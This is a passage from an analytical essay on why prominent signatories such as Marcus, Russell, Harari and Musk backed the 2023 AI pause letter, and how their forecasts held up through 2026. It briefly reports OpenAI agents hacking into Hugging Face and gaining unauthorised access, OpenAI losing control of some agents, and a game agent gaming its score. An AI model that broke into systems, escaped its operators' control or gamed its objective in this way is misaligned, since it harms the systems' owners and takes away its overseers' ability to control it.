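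### The "information apocalypse"

Marcus made bolder forecasts than Bengio or FLI. In an essay for Scientific American he had already warned that chatbots could create "an avalanche of misinformation". The computing magazine Communications of the ACM introduced another of his essays with his description of such systems as "a real and imminent threat to the fabric of society". On 5 April 2023 he told Marketplace that the world was about to enter an information apocalypse and that the 2024 US election was "going to be a train wreck". He expected so many fake news stories that people would end up believing nothing.

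Marcus was predicting harm from models that anyone could already use, so whether he was right does not depend on how good GPT-5 is.

The election forecast had a date, and it looks wrong. The fake Biden robocall in New Hampshire was the sort of trick he had in mind, but the November election produced a clear winner and the loser conceded the next day. Voters had plainly not lost all trust in what they heard. The broader forecast is harder to judge. Marcus himself said in the April interview that misinformation might already have risen "but we don't really know", because it is hard to measure. If so, it is also hard to show whether he was right. Marcus (2026) nevertheless wrote on X in June 2026 that essentially every warning of this kind he had issued had come true, but the train wreck he forecast for the election is at least one exception.

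His remarks about control have held up much better. He told Marketplace that nobody really knew how to control ChatGPT, which he compared to a bull in a china shop, and that the problem would get worse as companies gave AI more authority. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face three years later.

### Waiting for laws

When the six months ended, Marcus complained that there had been "lots of photo opportunities, but not enough action". In his statement for the Future of Life Institute, he wrote that no new laws had passed and that no major company had committed to being open about its training data. He added that nobody had found a way to stop language models making things up or to guarantee that they would behave ethically, and that criminals were starting to exploit them. He was "just as concerned now as I was then, if not more so".

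Each of these complaints follows from his March argument. Bengio and Tegmark were pleased with how politicians had reacted, while Marcus judged the letter by whether anyone had passed a law. A week later, in the SHIFT podcast episode *Did the AI Pause Letter Change Anything?* (2023), he discussed what had and hadn't changed.

The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, so the complaint about laws is no longer true everywhere, but it is still largely true in the United States. In the October 2026 Associated Press article *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council*, Izaguirre (2026) reported that Congress had "proven inactive" and that President Trump had just signed an agreement on voluntary steps that mostly let the companies police themselves.

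Marcus kept asking for rules in the meantime. He testified to the Senate in May 2023. In his September 2024 book, *Taming Silicon Valley*, he argued that AI companies want the public to bear the costs of disinformation and voice-cloning scams "without them paying a nickel" (quoted in Hendrix, 2024, *Gary Marcus Wants to Tame Silicon Valley*). His decision to write the book suggests that he wanted more from the letter than a delay to OpenAI's next model.

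### GPT-5 as evidence

By 2025, Marcus was better known for calling AI overrated than for calling it dangerous. That February, in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, Marcus (2025) argued that pure scaling, which means building the same kind of model with more data and computing power, had failed to produce AGI despite about half a trillion dollars of investment. When GPT-5 appeared in August, he told Lichtenberg (2025), in *‘It’s almost tragic’*, that it was "underwhelming". He said it was not a terrible model, but OpenAI had more or less sold it as AGI, "and it just isn't". His New York Times essay the following month ran under a headline about the fever dream of imminent superintelligence breaking.

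Sacks concluded from the GPT-5 launch that the doomers had been wrong. Marcus agreed that the model was disappointing, but his reasons for signing still hold because they did not depend on GPT-5 being brilliant. He had said that larger models would still be unreliable, as GPT-5 turned out to be.

But the launch weakens the case for the pause he endorsed. If the next model was only a modest improvement, delaying it by six months would have prevented little harm, and rules for the models already in use would have done more good. The launch also could hardly have embarrassed him, because a brilliant but erratic GPT-5 would have suited his argument just as well. A model that people can rely on, or years of heavy use without serious damage, could count against him. Between the letter and GPT-5, many millions of people used chatbots that still made things up, with little new regulation in America.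 There was real harm, but society held together, which is stronger evidence against the word "imminent" than any of GPT-5's test scores.

### A second call for a pause

In *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI*, published on 9 September 2026, three days before Amodei's essay on slowing down, Marcus (2026) asked the public to stop using the technology. Hubinger, still at Anthropic, had just written that the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was more than 10 percent, and that there was no plan yet for making a superintelligence safe. Marcus gave extinction a low probability, or "p(doom)", because he thought people were too resilient and too widely spread for machines to wipe them out. But his "p(dystopia)" was high. He was thinking of engineered diseases, wars started or worsened by AI-made disinformation, and attacks on critical infrastructure.

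He wanted companies to pause building, "or at least deploying", AI that nobody can trust to follow human values, and to stop giving it access to the internet. He again said that the machines were too unreliable, not too smart, and that people were giving them too much power. He had given the same explanation in 2023, and his remedy now matched it because it covered the use of AI as well as its training. The pause would last until AI was reliable, whereas the letter had specified a number of months. Like Aguirre, he would make companies meet the condition before going ahead, but he saw no reason for a permanent ban, even on superintelligence.

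Marcus's technical proposal, to make determinism the central aim of AI research, is less convincing. Determinism means that a program always gives the same output for the same input. He notes that no search engine or route planner has ever unexpectedly hacked a website, but a route planner is safe largely because it can do so little, which was his own point about access. Engineers can make a language model deterministic too, and it will then repeat the same mistake every time it gets the same input.

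Marcus chose a boycott because he had lost faith in the government. He had left the 2023 Senate hearing feeling optimistic, but nothing substantial had come to a vote since. Moriarty (2026) reports in *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths* that he warned in October that AI would cost lives and that neither self-regulation nor the White House's safety framework was enough.

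### Scepticism after the Riemann hypothesis

By the autumn of 2026, "mediocre" no longer described the best models. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics, that he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof is in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Landymore (2026) reported in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library confirmed the proof on 21 November. With the title *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) made fun of people who still thought that language models only parrot text.

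In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, published two days after the release, Marcus (2026) called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but denied that AGI had arrived. He wrote that Alpöge had guided the work for months and had relied on Lean and on a library of more than two million lines of checked mathematics. Medicine and business have nothing comparable. The result reminded him of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997 and changed little outside chess. He also complained that the proof was 250,000 pages long. It was actually about 60,000 pages, and Alpöge admitted the next day that the larger figure was a joke.

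Marcus is right that the proof does not show that Claude is reliable. A model can make many errors and still produce a correct proof if another program rejects every faulty step. The comparison with Deep Blue is weaker, because Deep Blue could only play chess, while Claude is a general-purpose model and only the checking tools were specific to mathematics.

Yudkowsky drew the opposite lesson. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as expecting the same methods to make AI very good at anything people can test definitively, including building better AI. He added that a week earlier forecasters had still expected the proof in 2035. Hacking is also easy to test, since a break-in either works or fails. If Yudkowsky is right, unreliable models can become extremely capable in some of the most dangerous fields first.

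None of this changes why Marcus signed in 2023, because that depends on what he believed then. But he underestimated how capable these models would become, and his argument now needs some revision. He had treated access as something people give a machine, so the machine's intelligence hardly mattered. At Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents were good enough at hacking to gain access nobody had given them.

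## Other signatories: Russell, Harari, Tallinn and 37 experts who were asked why they signed

Like Marcus, many less famous signatories supported the spirit of the letter despite seeing problems with it. In April and May 2023, two MIT students, Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, asked some of the earliest signatories why they had signed. Most of those who answered had expected neither a pause nor a catastrophe.

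### The MIT survey

For *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) emailed the first hundred signatories with public email addresses. They also emailed nearly every early signatory connected with MIT, since a message from an MIT address was sure to reach them. They sent 143 emails and got 37 contributions, 21 in conversation and the rest in writing. The group covered five continents and included retired academics, active researchers, law professors and chief executives.

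People without time for an interview could fill in a questionnaire of either 20 or 11 questions. They rated many statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Separate statements covered whether a moratorium on AI was necessary and whether it would happen, so a person could support a pause without expecting one. Others covered how well the letter reflected the person's own thoughts, and whether AI with unintended aims was a greater worry than AI in malicious hands. Struckman and Kupiec put the scores in an appendix and based their argument mainly on what people had told them.

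Almost none of the respondents had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and more than a few thought a pause was unrealistic or the wrong step. A large majority did not foresee the apocalyptic scenario that parts of the letter warn about. But they all thought companies were developing AI too fast, and all the interviewees considered the letter valuable.

Some signatories disagreed with much of the letter. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates, a research director at Northeastern University, thought FLI had made the wrong request for the wrong reasons. One anonymous signatory had not read the whole text. Others liked the idea of a pause. Peter Reiner, who studies the ethics of neuroscience at the University of British Columbia, thought it would be wise to give everybody a chance to breathe.

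Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, said he did not believe anyone who signed had expected a pause. He was guessing about the others, but none of the signatories the students spoke to had much confidence that a pause would happen. That makes Tegmark's later claim about his own expectations easier to believe.

### Three audiences

The respondents signed mainly to get attention from AI developers, regulators and the public.

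Many of the signatories were technologists and did not blame the people building the models. Phillip Isola, a computer vision researcher at MIT who had spent a year at OpenAI, attributed the speed of AI development to competition. Benjamin Kuipers of the University of Michigan thought a pause was unlikely, partly because no company trusted the others to join in. On this view, the letter could help by giving a cautious company an excuse to slow down. Reiner thought it offered "some cover" and that companies probably had slowed, though he admitted that nobody could know. Perilli did not think that people with a once-in-a-lifetime chance to deliver AGI would let researchers or ethicists get in their way. Perilli has mostly been right, since OpenAI's pauses in 2026 came after problems with its own models.

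Others hoped to reach governments. "A thousand signatures won't make a difference. Regulators will," said Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics in Bristol. Perilli considered the letter the only way to win so much attention from the press and regulators. John Edwards, a retired business school professor, doubted that governments understood technology as anything except a source of tax. Isola was encouraged by how quickly the Biden administration was moving. He expected the administration to "mess it up", but he preferred that to ignoring the problem.

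Some signatories were addressing a third audience, the public. Baeza-Yates disagreed with the letter but signed it because he knew the famous names on it could make an impact. Vardi valued it as the first public statement in which many technology leaders said that AI was too important to leave to the free market. Joe Kwon, who works on making models behave as expected in new situations, said he would be happy with the publicity even if the moratorium failed.

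Olle Häggström, another signatory, later judged the letter in the same way. He told Analytics India Magazine that it was not a failure, because it had put the risks of AI on the public agenda. The students had recorded similar hopes within weeks of the letter's release, which suggests that this view was not just consolation for a pause that never happened.

### What worried them

James Koppel, a software researcher, was one of the few respondents whose greatest fear was extinction. He did not think anyone could safely develop systems more powerful than GPT-4, and he argued that even a 1 percent chance of wiping out humanity was reason enough not to build them. Like Aguirre's argument, this is not a prediction of disaster. He signed with a modest aim, saying he would do a lot to convince one person to take the risks more seriously.

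Vardi, by contrast, said people had to deal with the present danger. "Doomsday is not upon us," he said, adding that he was not saying whether it was coming.

Most of the respondents' worries stemmed from the fact that nobody understands how the largest models reach their answers. This makes it hard to give a model the right goal. Struckman and Kupiec give the example of a program told to get the highest score in a racing game. It drives in circles collecting coins that keep reappearing and never finishes the course. Andrew Barto, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, said that a system will optimise whatever objective people specify, and that they do not know beforehand what the best solution will look like. A more powerful system could do serious damage in the same way.

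Barto and Winfield also thought the companies were breaking ordinary rules of engineering. Barto said that a civil engineer with a new kind of bridge would not just build it and let the public try it. Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist at the University of the Witwatersrand in South Africa, explained why the usual habit of releasing software and fixing it later might fail. He could imagine a future in which people get only one attempt at making AI safe, though he did not say it was likely.

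Most interviewees mentioned job losses. They also talked about misinformation, people growing too attached to chatbots, wealth and power concentrating in a few companies, and the treatment of low-paid data labelers and content moderators. Very few mentioned the environment.

Several signatories did forecast how people would use AI, often systems they already had. Vardi expected phishing emails, which trick people into giving away passwords or money, to become more common and more convincing. Isola considered it "a sure thing" that many countries would adapt these models for war. Reiner predicted a bigger change in jobs than any in history. GPT-5's uneventful release has little bearing on these forecasts, which would have to be checked against figures on crime, war and employment.

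The respondents' worries are close to a list that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) published two days after the letter's release. Asked whether it cared about present harms, FLI named discrimination, misinformation, concentrated economic power, effects on workers, weapons and environmental damage. The letter covers these harms much less, so many respondents' reasons for signing fit FLI's follow-up better than the text they had signed.

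They also wanted very different rules, though none would have left AI entirely to the market. Perilli did not want OpenAI or any other company to stop what it was doing, while Vardi and Isola, with varying confidence, mentioned controls like those on nuclear and biological weapons.

### How far to trust the survey

Struckman and Kupiec wrote the paper for a university course, and they admit that their sample was very small and biased. Only about a quarter of the people they contacted contributed, and those with something to say were probably more likely to reply. The paper gives no number for the "large majority" who did not foresee an apocalypse. If it was 30 of the 37, they would be only a fifth of the people contacted, and those who did not reply may all have foreseen one. So the survey cannot establish what most early signatories believed, let alone the tens of thousands who signed later.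 It does show that a fair number of the experts on the list signed for reasons other than fear of an apocalypse.

The students also did not survey experts who had refused to sign, so nobody can tell from their results whether signatories were more worried than their colleagues or just more willing to sign things. They interpreted many answers through the idea of Moloch, Tegmark's nickname for destructive competition, though none of their interviewees had used the word. They put the number of signatures at over 50,000, nearly twice the number on FLI's list of 5 May.

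Most of the interviews took place between three and six weeks after the letter's release. By then, Google's chief executive had declined to commit to a pause and critics had called the letter hype, so the respondents had some reason to play down both their hopes and their fears. But Vardi and Baeza-Yates let the students print their names next to remarks that make their signatures look odd. They would probably have given better explanations if they had only wanted to protect their reputations.

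The survey predates every successor to GPT-4, so its 37 answers are better evidence of why people signed than most of what famous signatories said later.

### What Russell said people had misunderstood

FLI named Stuart Russell, with Bengio, as an expert it had consulted on the letter's text, so he should know more about its purpose than the people in the survey. But he told CNN (2023) on 31 May that he "wasn't involved in writing" it, and he described its underlying concern as something he was inferring. Both accounts can be true if he commented on a draft without writing any of it. His explanation therefore carries more weight than an ordinary signatory's and less than Tegmark's or Aguirre's.

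He gave his fullest explanation on a World Economic Forum podcast, recorded within weeks of the letter's release and broadcast that August. He said there was "a lot of misunderstanding about the letter" and that some people thought it banned AI research. In his view, companies had developed a powerful technology before anyone had developed rules for it, and a pause would let regulation catch up because governments were moving more slowly than the technology. The forum used the same passage in a short video, *What The Letter Demanding To 'Pause AI Experiments' Is Really About*.

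The letter supports what he said about research, since FLI wanted most of it to continue. He went slightly beyond the letter when he described a pause in the "development and release" of stronger models, because FLI had asked only for a pause in training. His summary also left out the letter's most alarming question, about losing control of civilisation.

Elsewhere in the interview, he said he was "not too concerned at the moment" about GPT-4 escaping human control, because current language models were bad at long-term planning, though he noted that many people were trying to fix this. He thought misuse was already feasible. In his example, someone could have a model study a million people's social media pages in the morning and write each of them an article meant to weaken their support for Ukraine. If it worked on one in ten, the same person could send articles to 50 million people that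 afternoon and change five million minds.

In the spring of 2023, Yann LeCun accused people like Russell of being prophets of doom. "We're not predicting doom," Russell replied the next day. "We're saying we need to work on containment." He compared building AGI without a way to control it to running a nuclear power industry on uncontained explosions.

Russell also had a reason for acting early that did not depend on how close the danger was. Paul Berg, who helped organise the 1975 meeting at Asilomar, California, where biologists agreed on limits to genetic engineering, wrote in 2008 that it is too late to regulate a new technology once commercial interests dominate the discussion. ChatGPT had just made language models a big business, which could explain why Russell wanted a halt in 2023 and had not needed one in 2020. By Berg's standard, though, FLI may already have been too late, because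 Microsoft had invested heavily in OpenAI by then.

He wanted time for regulation, but when the interviewer asked what he was advising policymakers to do, he said he was not yet ready to list the rules. The rule he was surest of was that AI must never pretend to be human. A government could pass that law without a pause in training larger models.

Russell said in Business Today's *AI guru Prof Stuart Russell explains why he signed a letter* (2023), published on 11 April, that he did not want to stop the AI revolution, only to control AI that might exceed human abilities. He told CNN that he had been mostly sceptical of language models as a route to real intelligence, and that nobody had "the faintest idea" how far along the route they were. But he expected machines to overtake people at some point. In July 2023, Russell (2023) asked in *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate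 Hearing* how people could keep power for ever over entities that "will eventually become more powerful than us", a forecast that has no date and is not about the next model.

Russell's later language was harsher. Yicai Global's *AI Expert Stuart Russell Urges AI ‘Arms Race’ End, Safety First* reported in July 2025 that he hoped to reduce the "arms race mentality" in AI so that people could focus on safety. When he signed FLI's appeal against superintelligence that October, he said it was not "a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", as The Decoder reported. He had a good case when he said something similar about the pause letter, but the claim is harder to defend for the appeal, which calls for "a prohibition", even if it would end when its conditions are met.

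In February 2026 Russell told the news agency AFP that technology executives were in an arms race that risked wiping out humanity, and that he wanted governments to put on the brakes. NDTV's *AI Arms Race Is 'Russian Roulette With Humanity,' Warns Top Researcher* (2026) carried the interview. Russian roulette carries a risk of death, not a certainty of it. A player who spins the cylinder before each turn has a 58 percent chance of surviving three turns, and surviving them would not prove that the gun was empty. The comparison therefore fits what Russell said in 2023, although it suggests a much larger risk than any he put a number on then.

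He has also kept up his work on oversight. He was one of the experts who graded nine AI companies on safety for FLI, according to a summer 2026 issue of the newsletter in which Akhil had announced the pause letter. Most of the results were disappointing.

### Aliens and accountability

On 21 September 2023, a day before the six-month mark, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) published statements by eight prominent signatories, including Bengio and Marcus, in *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation of Advanced AI* (2023). FLI chose the eight, so they are even less of a random sample than the students' respondents, and all of them wrote after the pause had failed to happen. The statements are also of limited use for understanding motives, because only Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, explained why he had supported the letter. The others mostly wrote about the danger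 and what governments should do next.

| Signatory | Statement in September 2023 | Is it a forecast? |
|---|---|---|
| Stuart Russell | Success in AI would end human control, as Alan Turing warned in 1951, and governments had only now noticed | Conditional, with no date |
| Yuval Noah Harari | Without action now, people might lose control of the planet "within a few years" | Yes, but hedged |
| Steve Wozniak | The worst people in society "will" use AI as a weapon, and those responsible for harm must answer for it | Yes, about misuse |
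| Jaan Tallinn | He wanted the world to know that more and more AI experts were afraid | No |
| Danielle Allen, political scientist | Governments had begun to act and must keep up the pace | No |
| Rachel Bronson, head of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists | AI's creators were sounding an alarm, as the makers of the atomic bomb had | No |

Russell and Harari both compared AI to aliens, for different purposes. In Russell's story, a superior civilisation emails humanity to announce its arrival and gets an automatic out-of-office reply. He wrote that people finally came back to the office and read the email after the pause letter. He was mainly complaining about how long they had taken.

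Harari, the historian, asked readers to imagine that a fleet of intelligent aliens would reach Earth in a few years, and that they might cure cancer or might enslave or exterminate everyone. He wrote that leading AI experts had given such a warning six months earlier, except that this alien intelligence was coming from our own laboratories. That difference matters a great deal because companies, unlike an alien fleet, can be asked to pause and can decide not to build something.

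Harari also made the letter sound more certain than it was, since FLI had not said that such minds were coming. Anyone who read the letter as a forecast could therefore quote one of its best-known signatories in support. His own forecast is hard to judge because he said only that control "might" be lost, and only if nobody acted, which is compatible with almost any outcome. Three years later, people still run the planet, although OpenAI temporarily lost control of some of its agents.

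Wozniak, Apple's co-founder, stressed accountability more than anyone else in the release. He made the oversight argument, wanting laws that hold human beings responsible. Yet he also made the least hedged prediction of the group, writing that bad actors "will" weaponise AI. The fake Biden robocall four months later was a small example of what he meant.

Tallinn's account needs some caution because he also co-founded the Future of Life Institute (FLI), as its *Our Pause Letter, Six Months Later* mentions. He wrote that "we wanted to see how people responded" and that he had underestimated how much the public wanted regulation. This makes the letter sound like a test of opinion, but in March FLI had said it hoped companies would stop and coordinate. Still, people the students interviewed that spring did want the letter to draw public attention.

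### Did the signatures mislead readers?

Readers who see a thousand experts' names under a text about losing control of civilisation will naturally conclude that all of them fear this. If many of them worry more about fraud and unemployment, that conclusion is wrong, and the experts' reputations helped to spread it. Struckman and Kupiec credit the expert signatures with making the letter famous.

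The signatories said they had endorsed the letter's overall direction. "Obviously you don't agree with everything when you sign a document like this," Rosman said. He had weighed it up and found that, on average, it matched his beliefs. Koppel thought the aim was to unite as many people as possible on some common ground.

People who sign a petition for different reasons normally still support its request, so they can fairly be counted together. But Baeza-Yates thought FLI's request was wrong, and Perilli did not want any company to stop its work. They and the other signatories all believed that AI was moving too fast and that the public should hear about it, but FLI had asked for much more than that.

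The defence is also stronger when a signature expresses what someone wants than when it expresses what they believe. Suppose a doctor signs a statement that a drug may be deadly, when his real objection is to its price. He has misled his patients about the danger, even if there are good reasons to take the drug off the market. FLI used the signatures both to support a request and to show that experts were worried. It put its caveat about disagreement on a separate page that few newspaper readers would have seen.

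The signatures are good evidence that many experts thought companies were moving too fast, but poor evidence that those experts expected a catastrophe. It is therefore a mistake for critics to count them as 30,000 failed predictions, or for people who fear extinction to count them as 30,000 experts who agree with them.

The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" in 2026 partly avoided this problem. According to Deseret News (2026), quite a few added comments on why they were signing. Micah Carroll of OpenAI, for example, wrote about his fears of an international race. FLI could have printed a sentence or two from each of its best-known signatories, and readers would have known about Vardi's objections from the start.

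## Elon Musk: signing the letter and founding xAI in the same year

Newspapers put Elon Musk in their headlines more often than any other signatory. *Elon Musk Signs Open Letter Urging AI Labs to Pump the Brakes* (Perrigo, 2023) named him ahead of more than 1,000 others. Musk had registered his own AI company less than three weeks earlier, but the public did not find out until mid-April. Critics have called him a hypocrite ever since, and suspicion of his motives soon led people to distrust the letter too.

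Musk co-founded OpenAI in 2015 because he worried that Google would develop powerful AI and that other billionaires would control it, according to TIME (2026). He left OpenAI's board in 2018 and later became a critic of the company.

### The order of events

xAI was formed as X.AI Corp. on 9 March 2023, according to *Filing History* (2023), a page from SilverFlume, Nevada's online business registry. The filing came to light on 14 April, and IndustryWeek's *Elon Musk Forms X.AI Artificial Intelligence Company* (2023) pointed out that Musk had just called for a pause. Fox Business' *Elon Musk launches new artificial intelligence company, X.AI* reported that he was the company's sole director and that it had authorised the sale of 100 million shares.

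Musk almost certainly incorporated xAI before he signed the letter, although a 2026 courtroom report has him signing shortly before the incorporation. X.AI Corp. came into existence five days before OpenAI released GPT-4. The letter is about systems more powerful than GPT-4, and FLI dated it eight days after that model's release. The reporter may have been thinking of xAI's public launch in July.

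Musk registered xAI before the letter was published, which rules out the most flattering explanation, that he started the company only after asking everyone to stop and seeing that nobody would. But registering a company requires little more than filing a form, so it doesn't prove that he had already decided to train a model.

Other reports suggest that Musk's work on the company went beyond paperwork. Business Insider's *Elon Musk was reportedly working on his AI company* (2023) summarises a New Yorker article reporting that he was recruiting from competitors, including OpenAI, around the time of the letter. He had also been in contact with executives at Nvidia, a leading maker of AI chips. Reports in April said he was approaching researchers about a new laboratory and asking investors in Tesla and SpaceX to back it. The Verge's *Elon Musk founds new AI company called X.AI* (2023) mentions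 another report that he had bought thousands of graphics processors, the chips used to train AI models.

This evidence is weaker than the filing because The New Yorker relied on an unnamed source and none of the reports gives the dates when Musk hired people or ordered chips. But all the reports indicate that serious work was under way within weeks of the letter, and probably before it.

Musk publicly launched xAI on 12 July, 16 weeks after the date on the letter and well within the six-month pause it had proposed. The company had a website, no product and a staff of 12 including Musk, most of whom had worked at Google or DeepMind. Two days later he said it was "definitely in competition" with OpenAI (McBride and Metz, 2023, *Elon Musk asks why there’s no ‘massive evidence of aliens’*). Kyle Kosic, who had joined from OpenAI, told the same audience that the biggest danger of AI was a monopoly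 by a couple of companies.

On 3 November Musk announced that xAI would release its first AI, the chatbot Grok, to a select group the next day. He called it the best in existence "in some important respects", according to Fortune (2023).

| Date in 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 March | Musk incorporates X.AI Corp. in Nevada |
| 14 March | OpenAI releases GPT-4 |
| 22 March | Date on the pause letter |
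| 29 March | The letter becomes public with Musk's name on it |
| 14 April | The Nevada filing comes to light |
| 16 June | Musk says he had not expected anyone to agree to a pause |
| 12 July | Musk launches xAI |
| 22 September | The proposed six months end |
| 4 November | Planned release of Grok to a first group of users |

### What he said in 2023

Musk explained his signature on 16 June at VivaTech, a technology conference in Paris. "I didn't think anyone would actually agree to the pause," he said, but he had wanted it on record that he thought there should be one. *Elon Musk ‘didn’t think anyone would actually agree’ to A.I. pause* (Mollman, 2023) also quotes Google's chief executive, who had said in March that the letter's authors probably meant it as a conversation starter.

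The MIT students had heard much the same from other signatories that spring, so Musk's low expectations are believable. But when he described them in June, he already knew that no laboratory had stopped. Tegmark also knew this when he described his own expectations three months later.

Musk told the conference that AI would become far smarter than the smartest human and that the outcome could be catastrophic if people were careless, but that a good outcome was most likely. In July he said "digital superintelligence", AI smarter than any human at anything, was five or six years away, which means 2028 or 2029. He did not predict disaster from the next model, so a harmless GPT-5 in 2025 does not contradict what he said.

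On the day he launched xAI, Musk said that he would pause really advanced AI if he could, but "It doesn't seem like that is realistic." He had therefore decided to "grow an AI in a good way", as NBC San Diego's *Musk Discusses His New Company XAI, ‘Superintelligence,' and China* reported. He wanted to make the AI as curious and truth-seeking as possible, without programming morality into it, because, he said, programmers would have to choose whose morality to use and someone could later reverse it. He thought a curious AI would favour humanity because a world with people is more interesting than one without them. This is a thin basis for a safety plan, since finding something interesting doesn't prevent harming it, as when biologists dissect mice.

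His advice to legislators that day is hard to reconcile with the letter. FLI had wanted a government moratorium as a fallback, and Musk himself had called for strong regulation in June. Now he suggested that policymakers spend a few years learning about the technology before overseeing it. He also thought an industry body similar to the Motion Picture Association, Hollywood's trade group, would be useful. If superintelligence was five or six years off, a few years of study would have taken about half of that time, and xAI would have faced few rules while it caught up.

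When Grok came out in November, a user on X reminded Musk of the letter. He replied that he had signed it "knowing it was futile" and had only wanted to be "on record as recommending a pause", according to Benzinga's *Elon Musk Admits Signing Open Letter On AI Limits 'Was Futile'*. Reid Hoffman, whose company Inflection was another competitor, had already criticised him for recruiting an AI team while endorsing a pause.

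Musk gave the same account from June to November. It explains why he saw no point in waiting for others to stop, but not why he let people read his signature without knowing that he was about to enter the AI business himself.

### Under oath

Musk sued OpenAI, accusing Sam Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, of betraying a shared plan for it to remain a nonprofit. OpenAI argued that the suit was an attempt to hold it back for xAI's benefit. At the 2026 trial in Oakland, California, OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt brought up the pause letter and asked why Musk had not disclosed that he was setting up an AI company. Musk answered that the letter was "just an open, non-binding letter" that hundreds of other people had signed.

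Savitt was asking about disclosure, and the answer, though accurate, does not address that. It would be a good defence against a charge of breaking a promise, because the letter made a request of laboratories and did not commit its signatories to anything. Medical journals expect authors to disclose shares in a drug company so that readers can take them into account, even though the articles bind nobody. People who saw Musk's name on the letter in March 2023 could not take X.AI Corp. into account because they had not heard of it.

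Savitt pursued the theme for hours. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) reports that Savitt implied Musk worried more about safety whenever someone else was in charge. Musk tried and failed to keep xAI's safety record out of the trial, according to Ars Technica's *Elon Musk's 7 biggest stumbles on the stand at OpenAI trial* (2026). The Verge reported that when asked whether his worry about the profit motive undermining safety also applied to xAI, Musk conceded that it was an issue across the board.

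Testifying in 2026, Musk said xAI, by then part of SpaceX, was only "technically" a competitor of OpenAI and had a very small share of the market. The Next Web's *Musk calls himself 'a fool' on the stand* took Savitt to be implying that Musk was using the courts to slow a rival. In July 2023, when xAI had no product, Musk had called it "definitely" a competitor. He was recruiting customers and staff then and defending his motives for suing in 2026, and he seems to have described xAI to suit each purpose. That is a reason to be cautious about his accounts of his own motives in general.

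The court did not examine whether Musk's fears about AI were justified. The judge limited an expert's testimony on the subject. "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence," she told both sides, according to Fortune (2026). *Key Takeaways from Musk's OpenAI Trial Testimony*, by Seetharaman, Bensinger and colleagues, reports that when Musk's lawyer Steven Molo told her "we all could die", she found it "ironic" that Musk was creating a company in the same field despite these risks.

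On 18 May (KTVU, *Live updates*, 2026), the jury took less than two hours to decide that Musk had filed his suit too late. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described this ground as essentially a technicality, so the verdict is not evidence of why he signed the letter.

### His money and FLI

Musk gave FLI $10 million in 2015 and was one of its external advisers when the letter appeared, according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. Within two days of the letter's release, people were saying that he was trying to slow down the competition. Tegmark told Reuters that this was "quite hilarious", that Musk had played no part in drafting the letter, and that it was "not about one company", according to The Star's *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* (2023). The Nevada filing came out two weeks later and made the suspicion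 look more plausible.

Tegmark's statement about the drafting fits FLI's account of whom it consulted. A large donor can still influence an organisation without writing anything, if its staff avoid positions that would annoy him.

FLI's demands are better evidence of its independence. The audits, liability laws and tracking of computing power that the letter called for would all have applied to xAI once it had a large model. In 2025 FLI also called for a prohibition on superintelligence, which would bind xAI along with every other company. Musk did not sign that appeal. An organisation protecting xAI's interests would be unlikely to start such a campaign.

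The donation also counts in Musk's favour. He made it in 2015, eight years before he founded xAI, when there was little money to be made from language models, so he did not invent his concern about AI in March 2023 to hinder a rival. It is less clear that the concern was ever separate from a wish to be in charge, because he also co-founded OpenAI in 2015.

### Why he may have signed

#### To delay his rivals

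Musk prepared in advance, kept quiet about it and signed a request that placed little burden on his own company. One would expect all of this if he wanted OpenAI to lose time while he caught up.

The pause would have applied to xAI in principle, since FLI addressed all AI laboratories, but it covered only the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4. A company with no model could have spent the six months hiring researchers, buying chips and training anything up to GPT-4's level without breaking the terms, while OpenAI could not have trained a successor. For example, if xAI had been 18 months behind OpenAI in March 2023 and had kept working while OpenAI made no progress for six months, the gap would have shrunk to 12 months.

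Grok came out six weeks after the proposed six-month pause would have ended. xAI quite possibly trained it during the pause period, but this would have broken the pause only if Grok was more powerful than GPT-4. Musk boasted that it was far more advanced than existing models. If that was true, he was doing what he had asked others not to do, but the claim may have been advertising, and xAI may have stayed within the letter's limit throughout.

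Musk says in his defence that he knew the pause would not happen, in which case he can't have been counting on the delay. But signing took little effort, so even a small chance of delaying OpenAI would have made it worthwhile. A better objection is that Google and Anthropic were also behind OpenAI and their leaders did not sign, so being behind is not enough to make a chief executive want a pause. Those companies had more to lose from a pause than Musk did, though, because they already had models and could expect to reach the letter's limit sooner.

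#### Because he wanted a pause but did not expect one

Musk may have sincerely wanted everyone to stop, but joined the race to influence how it ended because he was sure they wouldn't. That would fit his description of xAI in July 2023 as a second-best solution. It would also fit his earlier decision to help found OpenAI in response to the danger of Google's AI.

He was still reasoning in this way in August 2026. SpaceX had just bought Cursor, which makes a coding tool, and Musk told its staff that AI would inevitably become impossible for humans to control, and that his company therefore had to build it before others did. Landymore (2026), in *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible*, objects that if nobody can control AI, it makes no difference who builds it.

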